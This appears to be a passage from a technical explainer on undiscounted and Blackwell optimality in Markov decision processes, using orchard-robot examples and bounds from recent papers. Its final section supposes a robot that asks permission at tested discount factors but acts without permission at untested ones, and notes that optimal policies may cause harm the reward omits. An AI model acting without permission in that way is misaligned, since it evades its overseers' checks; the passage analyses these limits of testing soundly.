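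Bias optimality rules out wrecking the irrigation system because doing so lowers the robot's bias by about a billion. But it compares bias only between policies with the same gain. If wrecking the system let the robot earn 2.001 per step afterwards, that policy would have the higher gain, and every criterion in the hierarchy, including Blackwell optimality, would require it. A discounting robot would make the same choice only if its effective horizon exceeded about a trillion steps.

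Bias optimality still doesn't account for harm that the reward function omits, such as damage to the neighbour's greenhouse. If a million steps of that damage shake down one extra apple, bias optimality requires the damage, while average optimality only permits it. Similarly, in the pruning example, asking permission and acting without it are both average-optimal, but only acting without it is bias-optimal. A more selective criterion therefore makes behaviour safer only if the reward function measures the harm.

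Average reward is much better at detecting permanent losses. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate how safe a system can be. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in an acceptable state and 0 for each step outside. It also changes the model so that a system that leaves the acceptable states never returns, even if the real system could recover. The gain of a policy then equals its probability of never leaving the acceptable states. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it crosses a steep bank, a policy that crosses once has a gain of 0.99, and a policy that keeps crossing forever has a gain of 0.

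In the reported tests on two standard control problems, a mass pushed along a line and an inverted pendulum, the method converged faster and gave better solutions than an earlier method that uses a discount factor, whose value affects which states count as safe. Its measure, the gain, still can't distinguish between violations at different times. If a violation is certain under every policy, all policies have a gain of 0, whether they fail at the second step or the millionth. The bias differs between these policies because here it equals the expected number of safe steps before the violation.

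### Using the criteria in practice

Average reward is also hard to optimise because it is so sensitive to permanent loss. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, but at each step it chooses with probability ε to drive into a ravine, where it earns 0 forever. Its average reward is 1 if ε is zero and 0 if ε is any larger. Its discounted value changes smoothly with ε. At γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 when ε = 0 to about 99 when ε = 0.0001. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that jumps like the one in average reward can make gradient methods inefficient, since these methods improve a policy through small changes.

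*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) makes a strong case for average reward when a task never ends and the agent can't represent every possible policy. It argues that discounting doesn't provide a proper objective in this situation, while average reward always gives a best policy among those the agent can represent. Under discounting, one policy may have a higher value than another from some states and a lower value from others, and the agent may be unable to represent a policy that is best from all of them.

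One remedy is to average a policy's discounted values over states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher show that this average equals g/(1 − γ) for every discount factor γ, where g is the policy's gain. Ranking policies by this average therefore gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whatever the discount factor.

Dewanto and Gallagher also recommend average reward for MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to every state. They state that gain optimality is then equivalent to Blackwell optimality, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a robot can strip a full tree for 2 apples, after which it must spend one step earning 0 while the tree recovers. It can instead pick gently for 1.5 apples, which leaves the tree full with probability 1/2 and otherwise requires the same recovery step. Both policies keep returning to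 both states and have a gain of 1. Starting from a full tree, stripping has a higher bias (1/2 versus 1/3) and is worth more at γ = 0.99 (100.50 versus 100.33), so only stripping is Blackwell optimal.

The standard algorithms are also less reliable without discounting. Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, and with discounting each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Without discounting, the basic method may not converge. Linear programming finds average-optimal policies efficiently, but most recent algorithms assume some structure in the MDP. One common assumption is that each policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. Checking this is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large model.

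Blackwell optimality is attractive because a designer need not know the right discount factor. Denis proposes it as the standard for calling an agent short-sighted, under which γ is myopic if it is too low to guarantee a Blackwell optimal policy. But computing such policies directly is complicated. Grand-Clément and Petrik found only two algorithms and knew of no available implementation of either. One, by Hordijk and colleagues, works with power series in place of ordinary numbers. The other solves a nested set of equations, with three linear programs at each of |S| + 1 stages, and runs in polynomial time for an MDP. For two-player games, *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a polynomial-time algorithm as an open question.

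Solving a discounted problem with γ very close to 1 is simpler but can run into rounding errors. Suppose two policies' rewards differ by +1 on the first step and −1 on the second, and both policies then earn 1 per step forever. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, each policy is worth about a billion, and their values differ by a billionth. Detecting that difference takes about 18 significant digits, but standard computer arithmetic carries about 16. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore advise a γ that is high enough for Blackwell optimality but not too close to 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "near-Blackwell-optimal" for algorithms that always find bias-optimal policies and could in theory reach every higher order of optimality if computer precision were unlimited.

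Approximate solutions can fail to achieve even the highest gain. Denis considers an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward or walk H steps to a place with a large reward. If staying gives 0.01, the far end gives 1 and H = 100, walking is better for every γ above about 0.955. At γ = 0.96, walking is worth 0.42 and staying 0.25. The largest possible value in this model is 25, so an algorithm that accepts errors of 1% of that maximum could choose staying, whose gain is a hundredth of the best.

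Learning from experience adds a further obstacle, because no finite amount of noisy data can prove that two policies have exactly the same gain. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes two policies, one with a gain of 2 and a good immediate reward, the other with a gain of 2 + θ and a poor immediate reward. The first is the only bias optimal policy if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. The paper's algorithm treats policies with nearly equal gains as tied, compares them on bias, and narrows its tolerance as data accumulates, so its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero.

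It is harder for an algorithm to determine when to stop. Boone and Tuynman prove that it can stop in finite time with a chosen level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equations for gain and bias, which compare each action with its alternatives. The same condition applies to average, bias and Blackwell optimality. Their proof covers MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it excludes environments with irreversible accidents.

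## What does the overtaking criterion add, and when is there no best policy?

Under the overtaking criterion, a policy is best if its running total of reward eventually catches up with every other policy's and doesn't fall behind again. The criterion needs no discount factor and counts a loss at any step in full, so it rejects a policy that has the robot wreck the irrigation system for the first million steps. However, two policies' totals can keep overtaking each other forever, and then the criterion ranks neither above the other.

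### From saving to Markov decision processes

The overtaking criterion comes from economists who wanted to plan for the distant future without discounting it. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much a nation should save, and refused to give later generations' enjoyment less weight than the present generation's. That left an infinite total to maximise. Ramsey avoided this by assuming a ceiling on well-being, called Bliss, and adding up how far each plan fell short of it. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker directly compared plans for building up capital by the total utility each had produced up to a given date, as that date moved further away. In 1967 David Gale studied the problem for an economy with many sectors.

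Researchers on MDPs were working on the same difficulty. In *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, Jonsson (2022) credits Arthur Veinott with introducing an averaged version of overtaking in 1966. In *Infinite-horizon Markov control processes with undiscounted cost criteria*, Hernández-Lerma and Vega-Amaya (1998) study criteria ranging from the long-run average to overtaking. Jonsson calls overtaking overselective because it can leave no optimal policy.

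### Two orchards that keep trading the lead

Let D(T) be a policy's expected total reward over the first T steps minus a rival's. Jonsson distinguishes three requirements:

- Strong overtaking: against every rival and from every starting state, the limit inferior of D(T) is at least 0. However small a margin one picks, the policy is eventually never behind by more than that margin.
- Weak overtaking: no rival strictly beats the policy, by the strong comparison, from every starting state.
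- Average overtaking: against every rival and from every starting state, the average of D(1), D(2), …, D(T) has a limit inferior of at least 0.

Suppose the robot must permanently choose one of two orchards. Orchard A yields 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, and orchard B yields 2 at every step.

| Steps so far | Total from A | Total from B | A's lead | Average lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
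| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | +1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | −1 | 0 |

Neither orchard strongly overtakes the other, and both are weakly overtaking optimal. The average lead tends to 0, so average overtaking ties them. Discounting does not. A's discounted advantage is

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

which is 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. It is positive at every γ below 1, so only A is Blackwell optimal. Average overtaking is equivalent to bias optimality in finite MDPs, as Jonsson notes, and here the two orchards have the same gain and the same bias. A wins under discounting only because its extra apple comes early.

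If the season has a known end, A is better when the number of steps is odd and B when it is even, however long the season. Brown, in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming* (1965), gives an example in which the only optimal plan alternates in this way between two decision rules as the steps run out. Brown also shows that some stationary policy, meaning one with a fixed action for each state, falls short of the optimum by less than a fixed amount, however long the horizon. In the orchard example, a robot that sticks to either choice is never more than one apple short.

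### An apple on loan

The trouble with the orchards comes from rewards that cycle. Difficulty can also arise in an aperiodic model, where the probability of being in each state settles down under any fixed policy. *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2017) gives an example with no cycles.

In the orchard example, the robot may borrow one apple from the neighbour, once, at any step. From the next step on, the neighbour asks for the apple back with probability 1/2 at each step, and the robot returns it one step after the request. The robot's expected total is the probability that it still has the apple. If it borrows at step 1, this probability is 1/4 after four steps and 1/8 after five. If it borrows at step 2, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4. Each step of delay doubles the expected total at every later date, so borrowing later is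 always better. But never borrowing gives a total of 0, which is worse than borrowing at any step.

Whether these plans count as optimal depends on how the criterion is worded. The leads all shrink to zero, so every one of these plans is strongly overtaking optimal in Jonsson's sense. If the criterion instead requires a policy to be at least level with each rival from some step on, with no margin, then no plan meets it. With discounting, borrowing at step 1 is worth (1 − γ)(2 + γ)/(2 − γ), which is positive for every γ < 1, and any delay reduces that value. The Blackwell optimal policy therefore borrows at once, whereas comparing finite totals favours ever longer delay.

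*A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999) describes an aperiodic model of Brown's in which no policy is overtaking optimal, but one is strongly overtaking optimal among the stationary policies. The borrower's case is similar, since a stationary borrower either borrows at once or never does, and borrowing at once is better. Nowak and Vega-Amaya then construct an aperiodic model that approaches its long-run behaviour geometrically fast but has no strongly overtaking optimal policy, even among the stationary ones.

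Two stationary policies can keep alternating in the lead without a lasting cycle, as when one policy's lead over the other is +1, −1/2, +1/4, −1/8 and so on. In a finite aperiodic MDP, if the overtaking criterion finds no best policy among the stationary ones, the leads must shrink toward zero in this way. This is because the lead of one stationary policy over another with the same gain converges to the difference in their biases, so a bias optimal policy can fall behind only by amounts that shrink to zero. The two policies may still behave very differently, but the difference in their total reward eventually becomes negligible.

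### Settling for a policy that no rival beats

Sporadic overtaking is a weaker criterion. A policy qualifies if no rival is strictly ahead at every sufficiently long horizon, so it only has to match or beat each rival at infinitely many horizons. Flesch and colleagues prove that if every transition is certain, some stationary policy qualifies. Every Blackwell optimal policy does too, but some qualifying policies are not Blackwell optimal. Suppose the robot can borrow an apple as often as it likes but must return it at the next step. If it borrows whenever it can, its total alternates between 1 and 0, so a robot that never borrows is level at every second step and qualifies. Only borrowing whenever possible is Blackwell optimal, because each apple arrives one step before it is returned and discounting gives the earlier step more weight.

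The same idea can break ties at a fixed discount factor. When γ is about 0.707, the orchard robot's two original policies are worth the same over an infinite future. But hand-picking has more discounted reward at every finite horizon, because the cart catches up only in the limit. Sporadic overtaking therefore selects hand-picking.

A policy that is optimal under the overtaking criterion may not be optimal for any finite horizon. Flesch and colleagues describe a choice between receiving 0 forever and taking a single reward of 1 followed by −3 at every later step. A robot that can steal an apple and then pay fines for the rest of its life faces this kind of choice. Never stealing is strongly overtaking optimal, but for every known finite horizon, the best plan is to steal only at the last step, before any fine is due. This is possible because the overtaking criterion compares a policy with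 rivals fixed in advance, and a rival chosen to suit a known horizon can still do better.

When transitions are random, there may be no best policy. No plan is optimal under sporadic overtaking in the borrowing example with the random request, and Flesch and colleagues build a similar example for any chosen discount factor. Even when every transition is certain, there may be no best policy if the agent can randomise. Suppose the robot can borrow only once and must return the apple at the next step. Every plan without randomness ends with a total of 0. A robot that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to borrow always has some chance of holding the apple, so its expected total stays positive. A coin that makes it wait longer on average eventually gives a higher expected total, so no coin is best.

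The overtaking criterion is also useful for safety requirements. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) applies it to the probability of reaching a target or avoiding a bad state over long but finite horizons. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of an accident at each step and another has a 2% chance. An accident is eventually certain under both, so average reward ranks them equally. But the first policy has about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, compared with about 13% for the second. The first is safer over every finite horizon, so the overtaking criterion rejects the second. Here too, the paper gives an example with no overtaking optimal strategy.

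*Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* applies overtaking to individual runs as well as to expected totals. Comparing individual runs can reward endless gambling. In an example by Flesch and colleagues, an agent may repeat a fair bet that wins or loses 1, and stop when it likes. An agent that bets until it is 10 ahead reaches that target with probability 1. An agent that aims for 11 also reaches its target with probability 1 and ends up with more, so no target is best. The expected total at any date fixed in advance is 0 for every target.

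### What a patient ranking has to look like

Jonsson approaches the problem from the other direction, by asking what a reasonable ranking of reward streams should satisfy if it doesn't discount. There are five axioms:

- More reward at one step, and no less at any other, makes a stream strictly better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop after n steps, for every large enough n, it is at least as good when neither stops.
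- Putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking.

Average reward violates the first axiom, as in the irrigation example. Blackwell optimality, which ranks by discounted value for all γ near 1, violates the second because it gives slightly more weight to earlier rewards and so puts 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, ….

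Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies all five axioms, any policy it makes optimal among stationary policies is also average overtaking optimal among them. So a designer can't use the axioms to justify a stationary policy that fails the average overtaking criterion. But the axioms don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists, because strong overtaking satisfies all five and sometimes has no optimal policy. To guarantee one, Jonsson also requires the ranking to compare every pair of streams that stationary policies generate and to satisfy a continuity condition. The ranking then matches average overtaking on those streams. Jonsson reports adding these two requirements more out of necessity than for any ethical or economic reason.

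A second proof replaces them with a compensation principle. If a stream has a long-run average, then delaying it by one step and giving the agent that average in the first step leaves the agent equally well off. For example, 4, 0, 4, 0, … is as good as 2, 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Together with the first and fifth axioms, this principle implies average overtaking.

It also settles the case of the two orchards. A's running lead, +1, −1, +1, −1, …, is itself a stream with an average of 0. By the compensation principle, this stream is as good as 0, +1, −1, +1, …. Subtracting the second stream from the first gives +1, −2, +2, −2, …, which is the sequence of differences between A's yield and B's. By the fifth axiom, the orchards are therefore equally good. Strong overtaking can't compare the two streams, so it violates the compensation principle.

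These results cover only expected rewards, so they don't describe a risk-averse agent. Jonsson leaves open whether the five-axiom result holds in finite MDPs when policies may change over time.

Other rules for patience can fail even in a tiny model. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that give every single step a weight of zero and care only about infinite sets of steps. It reports Abraham Neyman's result that, in a finite MDP, any Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every valuation that obeys the "time value of money" principle. Under this principle, a reward stream whose running total is never behind another's must be worth at least as much.

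Their counterexample drops the principle. At every odd step, the agent chooses between 1 now and 0 next, or 0 now and 1 next. The valuation puts half its weight on the odd steps and half on certain even steps, which are so sparse that collecting the late reward once every 2ⁿ steps earns the second half in full, for any n. The total payoff is then 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Collecting the late reward less often always raises the payoff, but never collecting it drops the payoff to 1/2. The valuation is highly contrived, but the example shows that patience alone doesn't guarantee a best policy, even with three states and no randomness.

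### The robot that never sells its cider

Blackwell's existence theorem covers only finite MDPs. When there are infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. Suppose the robot has one cask of cider to sell, and the cider improves with age. After t steps the cask sells for t/(t + 1), so the price rises towards 1 without reaching it. The state has to record the cider's age, which has no upper limit.

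Selling after t steps is worth γ^t · t/(t + 1). Waiting one more step multiplies the price by (t + 1)²/(t(t + 2)) but discounts it by another factor of γ. Waiting is therefore better exactly when γ is above 1 − 1/(t + 1)². At γ = 1 − 1/n², selling after n − 1 steps and selling after n steps are both optimal.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Best time to sell | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
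| 0.75 | 4 | 1 or 2 steps | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 or 10 steps | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 or 100 steps | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 999 or 1,000 steps | 0.998 |

As γ approaches 1, the best waiting time grows without limit, so any fixed selling date eventually becomes too early. Never selling earns 0, which is worse than any sale. Therefore, no policy is Blackwell optimal. The overtaking criterion doesn't pick a best policy either, because selling one step later always gives a higher total. Under average reward, all the plans tie, including never selling.

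A near-optimal policy still exists. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* calls a policy Blackwell ε-optimal if it comes within ε of the best value for every γ close enough to 1. Selling after 200 steps brings in about 0.995, so it meets this test for ε = 0.01. A robot following this policy sells the cask, and the designer gives up at most a hundredth of the cask's limiting price.

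Some relations between criteria that hold in finite MDPs also fail when the state space is infinite. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, constructs a Blackwell optimal policy that isn't average optimal, even though rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many actions. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, give a model where a rule that changes over time is better than every stationary one.

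Uncertainty about the model can have a similar effect. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies robust MDPs, in which the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within some range and judges each policy by its worst case. The worst case can change with γ, so a policy's value need not be a ratio of polynomials in γ, and the argument that the ranking of policies flips only finitely many times no longer applies. In the paper's counterexample, the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no Blackwell optimal policy exists.

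### Reading a limiting policy as a prediction

An agent's limiting policy as γ approaches 1 can be a misleading forecast of what a very patient agent will do. In the cider example, every discounting robot eventually sells. But at any given age of the cask, all robots with γ close enough to 1 keep waiting. At 500 steps, for example, every robot with γ above about 0.999996 waits. Taken age by age, the limiting policy is therefore "always wait", which no discounting robot follows.

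The limiting policy matches a patient robot's opening moves but not its outcome. For any number of steps chosen in advance, a patient enough robot spends all of them waiting. But patient robots eventually sell and collect nearly 1, while the limiting policy never sells and collects 0. A tester who watched a patient robot do nothing but wait for a million steps could not conclude that it would never sell. For the robot that can steal an apple, the overtaking optimal policy differs from the best finite plan only at the last step of a season with a known end, when the finite plan steals and the overtaking optimal policy does not.

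In a finite MDP, a Blackwell optimal policy is also optimal for actual discounting agents once γ is high enough, so this gap between the limit and the agents approaching it closes. The required γ can be extremely high. If the cider stops improving after a million steps, the model becomes finite and the Blackwell optimal policy is to sell then. But this is optimal only when γ is at least 1 − 10⁻¹², an effective horizon of a trillion steps. At γ = 0.99, the robot still sells after 9 or 10 steps.

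## How long must the horizon be before behaviour settles?

In a finite MDP, optimal behaviour stops changing once the discount factor passes the Blackwell threshold. The threshold always lies below 1, but it can be so close to 1 that no practical agent plans that far ahead.

Suppose the orchard robot has one chance to decide whether to fell an old tree. Felling it brings a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Leaving it brings nothing now and a small reward ε at every later step. The standing tree is worth εγ/(1 − γ), so the robot fells it when γ is below 1/(1 + ε) and keeps it when γ is above that threshold.

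| ε | Switch at γ | Effective horizon at the switch, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,001 |
| 0 | no switch | none |

Felling is best at every γ if ε is exactly 0, but any robot that is patient enough keeps the tree if ε is even slightly positive. An arbitrarily small change in the model can therefore switch the limiting policy from felling to keeping and raise the Blackwell threshold from 0 to almost 1. Boone and Tuynman note that, when the data are noisy, this discontinuity complicates any method that relies on the threshold.

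Distance to a reward affects the required horizon much less than a small difference in reward does. In Denis's example, an agent chooses between a reward of ε per step where it is and 1 per step H steps away. It switches to the distant reward at γ = ε^(1/H). With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, that is about 0.9954, which gives an effective horizon of 218 steps, about a fifth of the distance.

### One surviving policy is not enough

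The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. A weaker condition is that one particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal above some discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the two conditions can start to hold at different discount factors, and say that researchers have often overlooked this.

In their example, an agent chooses once among three sequences of rewards, each followed by zeros:

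- 1, 0, 0, worth 1 at every γ
- 0, 6, −8, worth 6γ − 8γ²
- 0, 8/3, −16/9, worth 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)²

The first sequence is best up to γ = 1/4, worse than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and best again from 1/2 onwards. It is the only Blackwell optimal choice. But at γ = 3/4 the third sequence is worth exactly 1, the same as the first, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that γ could return the third. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 3/4, even though the first sequence stays optimal from 1/2 onwards.

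Such ties occur only at isolated values of γ, so an exact solver is unlikely to encounter one. An approximate solver is more likely to be affected, because the third sequence's value is within half a percent of the best for every γ between 0.70 and 0.80.

### Bounding the threshold from the size of the model

A designer who knew the threshold, or any number above it, could find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving one ordinary discounted problem. In the felled tree example, a smaller ε always raises the threshold, so no single number works for all models. Any bound must depend on how small the differences in rewards and probabilities can be.

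Three quantities are enough: the number of states n, the largest absolute reward W, and a common denominator M for the transition probabilities. If every probability is a whole percentage, for example, M can be 100. All rewards must be whole numbers. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the tree with ε = 0.01 can be rescaled to a choice between 100 now and 1 per step later. That model has W = 100, M = 1 and three states: undecided, felled and standing.

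Grand-Clément and Petrik start from the polynomials in γ, of degree at most 2n − 1, whose roots include the points where two policies' values cross. Each polynomial also has a root at γ = 1, and clearing the denominators gives it integer coefficients of bounded size. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of such a polynomial, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients. The last crossing point, and therefore the Blackwell threshold, must be at least that far below 1.

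The bound holds regardless of which states lead to which, but it is very loose. For the tree with ε = 0.01, it guarantees that behaviour has settled by an effective horizon of about 2 × 10²⁶ steps, when behaviour actually settles at 101 steps.

Allamigeon and colleagues tighten the argument by comparing only policies that differ in one state. This is enough because a policy is optimal at a given γ exactly when no change of action in a single state improves it. The restriction lowers the degree of the polynomials to at most n − 1.

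They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. They then need to show that a positive root can't be too close to 0, which follows from a classical bound by Cauchy. If H is the largest absolute coefficient of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, every positive root is at least 1/(2H). This is because the non-zero term with the lowest power of ρ has a coefficient of at least 1 in size, and when ρ is tiny, the terms with higher powers are too small to cancel it. For the tree, the polynomial is 100ρ − 1, so H is 100 and the bound is 1/200. The actual root is 1/100.

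In general, one doesn't know the polynomial, only a limit on its coefficients. Allamigeon and colleagues derive that limit and obtain

1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

at the Blackwell threshold. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The effective horizon is 1/ρ + 1. For the tree this gives 2,401 steps, still about 24 times too many but far better than 10²⁶.

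### Rare events can demand enormous horizons

The factor M^(n−1) reflects a real difficulty. Suppose the robot can wait and earn nothing, or take a shortcut past a transformer and earn 1 apple. Six safeguards then operate, one per step, and each fails one time in ten. If any holds, the robot returns to its starting point and can choose again. If all six fail, it loses 1 apple per step forever.

Each use of the shortcut has a one in a million chance of causing the permanent loss, so the robot refuses the shortcut only if its effective horizon is longer than about a million steps. A seventh safeguard of the same kind would raise that threshold to about ten million steps, because the rarer the disaster, the further ahead an agent must look before avoiding it is optimal.

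The shortcut is an instance of the model that Allamigeon and colleagues use to prove a lower bound. For any M, W and n ≥ 2, there is an n-state MDP for which 1/ρ at the threshold is at least (2W − 1)M^(n−1). The shortcut has seven states, M = 10 and W = 1, so the bound is one million. Their upper bound for a model of that size is 280 million. Both bounds grow in the same way with M, but the upper bound has an extra factor that roughly doubles with each added state. It is not known whether that factor is necessary.

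Earlier examples had thresholds that approach 1 exponentially fast as states are added. Allamigeon and colleagues restate one by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) with n + 7 states and rewards of only 0 and 1. The effective horizon at its threshold is at least 2^(n/3) times a constant below 1/2, which is one of the transition probabilities. For n = 60, 2^(n/3) is about a million, so a model with 67 states can need a horizon of hundreds of thousands of steps. With the same number of states, the newer construction, whose only randomness is fair coin flips, needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps.

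A criterion less demanding than Blackwell optimality doesn't necessarily shorten the required horizon. The d-sensitive threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy meets the criterion of order d, where d = −1 is average reward and d = 0 is bias. It is never higher than the Blackwell threshold. In the shortcut example they are equal, because a robot that keeps using the shortcut eventually loses 1 apple per step forever, which gives it a lower average reward than a robot that waits. A discounting robot therefore needs a horizon of a million steps even to get the best average reward.

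### Shorter horizons when nothing is random

If every action has a certain result, M is 1 and the factor M^(n−1) disappears. The remaining bounds differ greatly between criteria. For models with 60 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the formulas of Allamigeon and colleagues give the following sufficient horizons:

| Transitions | Criterion | Sufficient effective horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips allowed | Blackwell | 5 × 10³⁵ |
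| All certain | Blackwell | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| All certain | Bias | 2.1 million |
| All certain | Average reward | 144,000 |

The last two figures come from the bound 1/ρ ≤ 4W · C(n + 1, d + 4), which applies here because d is small compared with n. For average reward, the bound grows with the cube of the number of states, as does an older result by Zwick and Paterson. Thresholds can also differ between criteria within one model. In the pruning example, both routes have a gain of 0, so the average-reward threshold is 0, while the bias and Blackwell thresholds are 0.8.

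For large deterministic models, the Blackwell figure can be improved. Two different sequences of small whole-number rewards can tie at k successive orders of the hierarchy only if they differ over a stretch whose length grows roughly as k². So when W is fixed, only about √n orders can matter, and the logarithm of the sufficient horizon grows no faster than √n · log n, whereas with random transitions it can grow in proportion to n. Part of this work corrects an earlier result by Gaubert and colleagues, which relied on a number theory theorem that omitted a necessary condition.

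Even deterministic models can require very long horizons. Any polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be turned into a model where the agent either stays put for a reward of 0 or goes round a loop whose successive rewards are the coefficients. The Blackwell threshold is then the polynomial's largest root below 1. Using polynomials with roots extremely close to 1, Allamigeon and colleagues construct models in which the logarithm of the required horizon grows at least as fast as the cube root of n log n. The gap between this lower bound and the upper bound of √n · log n remains open.

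These deterministic cases depend on finely tuned rewards. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) let an adversary choose the rewards and then add a little random noise to each. They prove that a standard method, restarted at ever longer horizons, solves the resulting games in polynomial expected time. Deterministic MDPs are a special case of these two-player games. Allamigeon and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Loff and Skomra that bounds the Blackwell threshold itself in such models, though only with high probability.

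The tree shows why noise helps. If ε is drawn uniformly from between −0.01 and 0.01, it has only a 1 in 200 chance of landing between 0 and 0.0001, where it pushes the switch above 0.9999. Noise doesn't help with the shortcut, because the long horizon there comes from the rarity of the disaster. Raising the shortcut's reward from 1 to 1.1 moves the required horizon from about 1 million steps to about 1.1 million.

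### When the model is uncertain

All of these bounds assume that the designer knows the model exactly. In robust MDPs, where the designer plans for the worst case, behaviour may never settle. *Beyond discounted returns* shows that if the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action, some fixed policy gets arbitrarily close to the best worst-case value as γ approaches 1, even if the exactly optimal action keeps changing. A true Blackwell optimal policy also exists for nearly all the sets of possible models used in practice, such as all distributions within a given distance of an estimate. Neither guarantee holds if the worst case links several actions in the same state.

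An agent can also learn the model from experience. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm tries actions at random and treats them as tied if their estimates differ by less than t^(−1/4) after t steps. Its probability of error tends to zero for every order of optimality up to Blackwell. The tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. It shrinks more slowly than the noise in the estimates, so true ties eventually stay within it and real differences eventually exceed it.

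It is harder to tell when the recommendation is right. The algorithm can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equations. That policy then remains the only solution under all sufficiently small changes to the model, and the algorithm stops once its margin of error is that small. If several policies satisfy the equations, arbitrarily small changes to the model can make different ones uniquely best, and no finite amount of data rules out all of those changes.

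The old tree example shows how much a fixed horizon matters. Suppose each observation of the tree's yield has a standard deviation of 1. Distinguishing ε = 0.0001 from ε = 0 then takes at least 100 million observations, and if ε is exactly 0, no number of observations can show that a very patient robot should fell the tree. For a robot with γ = 0.99, the right choice depends only on whether ε is above or below 0.0101. If ε is near 0, tens of thousands of observations are enough to establish that it is below this threshold.

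None of this covers irreversible harm, the case that matters most for safety, because Boone and Tuynman assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their algorithm must try every action repeatedly, which in the shortcut example would eventually cause the permanent loss.

### What a test at one horizon can establish

Suppose a tester finds that the optimal policy at γ = 0.999 asks for permission. If asking is strictly better than every alternative at that discount factor, it is also best at discount factors close enough to 0.999. Without more information about the model, the tester can't conclude that asking is best at any others.

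Testing more discount factors doesn't remove the difficulty. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of switching points placed anywhere between 0 and 1, some MDP has an optimal policy that alternates between two policies at exactly those points. The MDP needs only two more states than there are switching points. For instance, suppose acting without permission earns a robot 0.99940005 less than asking at the first step, 1.9994 more at the second and 1 less at the third. With discount factor γ, the total advantage of acting without permission is −(γ − 0.9995)(γ − 0.9999). The robot asks at 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.99999, but acts without permission between 0.9995 and 0.9999. It gains at most 0.00000004 in reward by doing so, yet any damage that the reward function omits could be large.

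Bad behaviour in a test may not persist at longer horizons either. A tester would see the robot take the shortcut at γ = 0.999 and at γ = 0.99999, but with a horizon of ten million steps the robot would not take it.

The result of a test above the Blackwell threshold holds for all longer horizons, but the general bounds on that threshold are far too large to use. A tester who has the exact model can instead check the policy found in the test directly. With 60 states and two actions in each, there are about 10¹⁸ policies, but the tester only needs to consider changing the action in one state at a time. This takes 60 comparisons, each showing whether one change ever becomes worthwhile between the tested γ and 1. If none does, the policy stays optimal at every longer horizon.

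That check still doesn't show that every optimal agent behaves the same way. Two routes through the orchard may earn identical rewards at every step while only one breaks the neighbour's greenhouse. Both are then optimal at every γ, and a test may happen to produce the harmless one.

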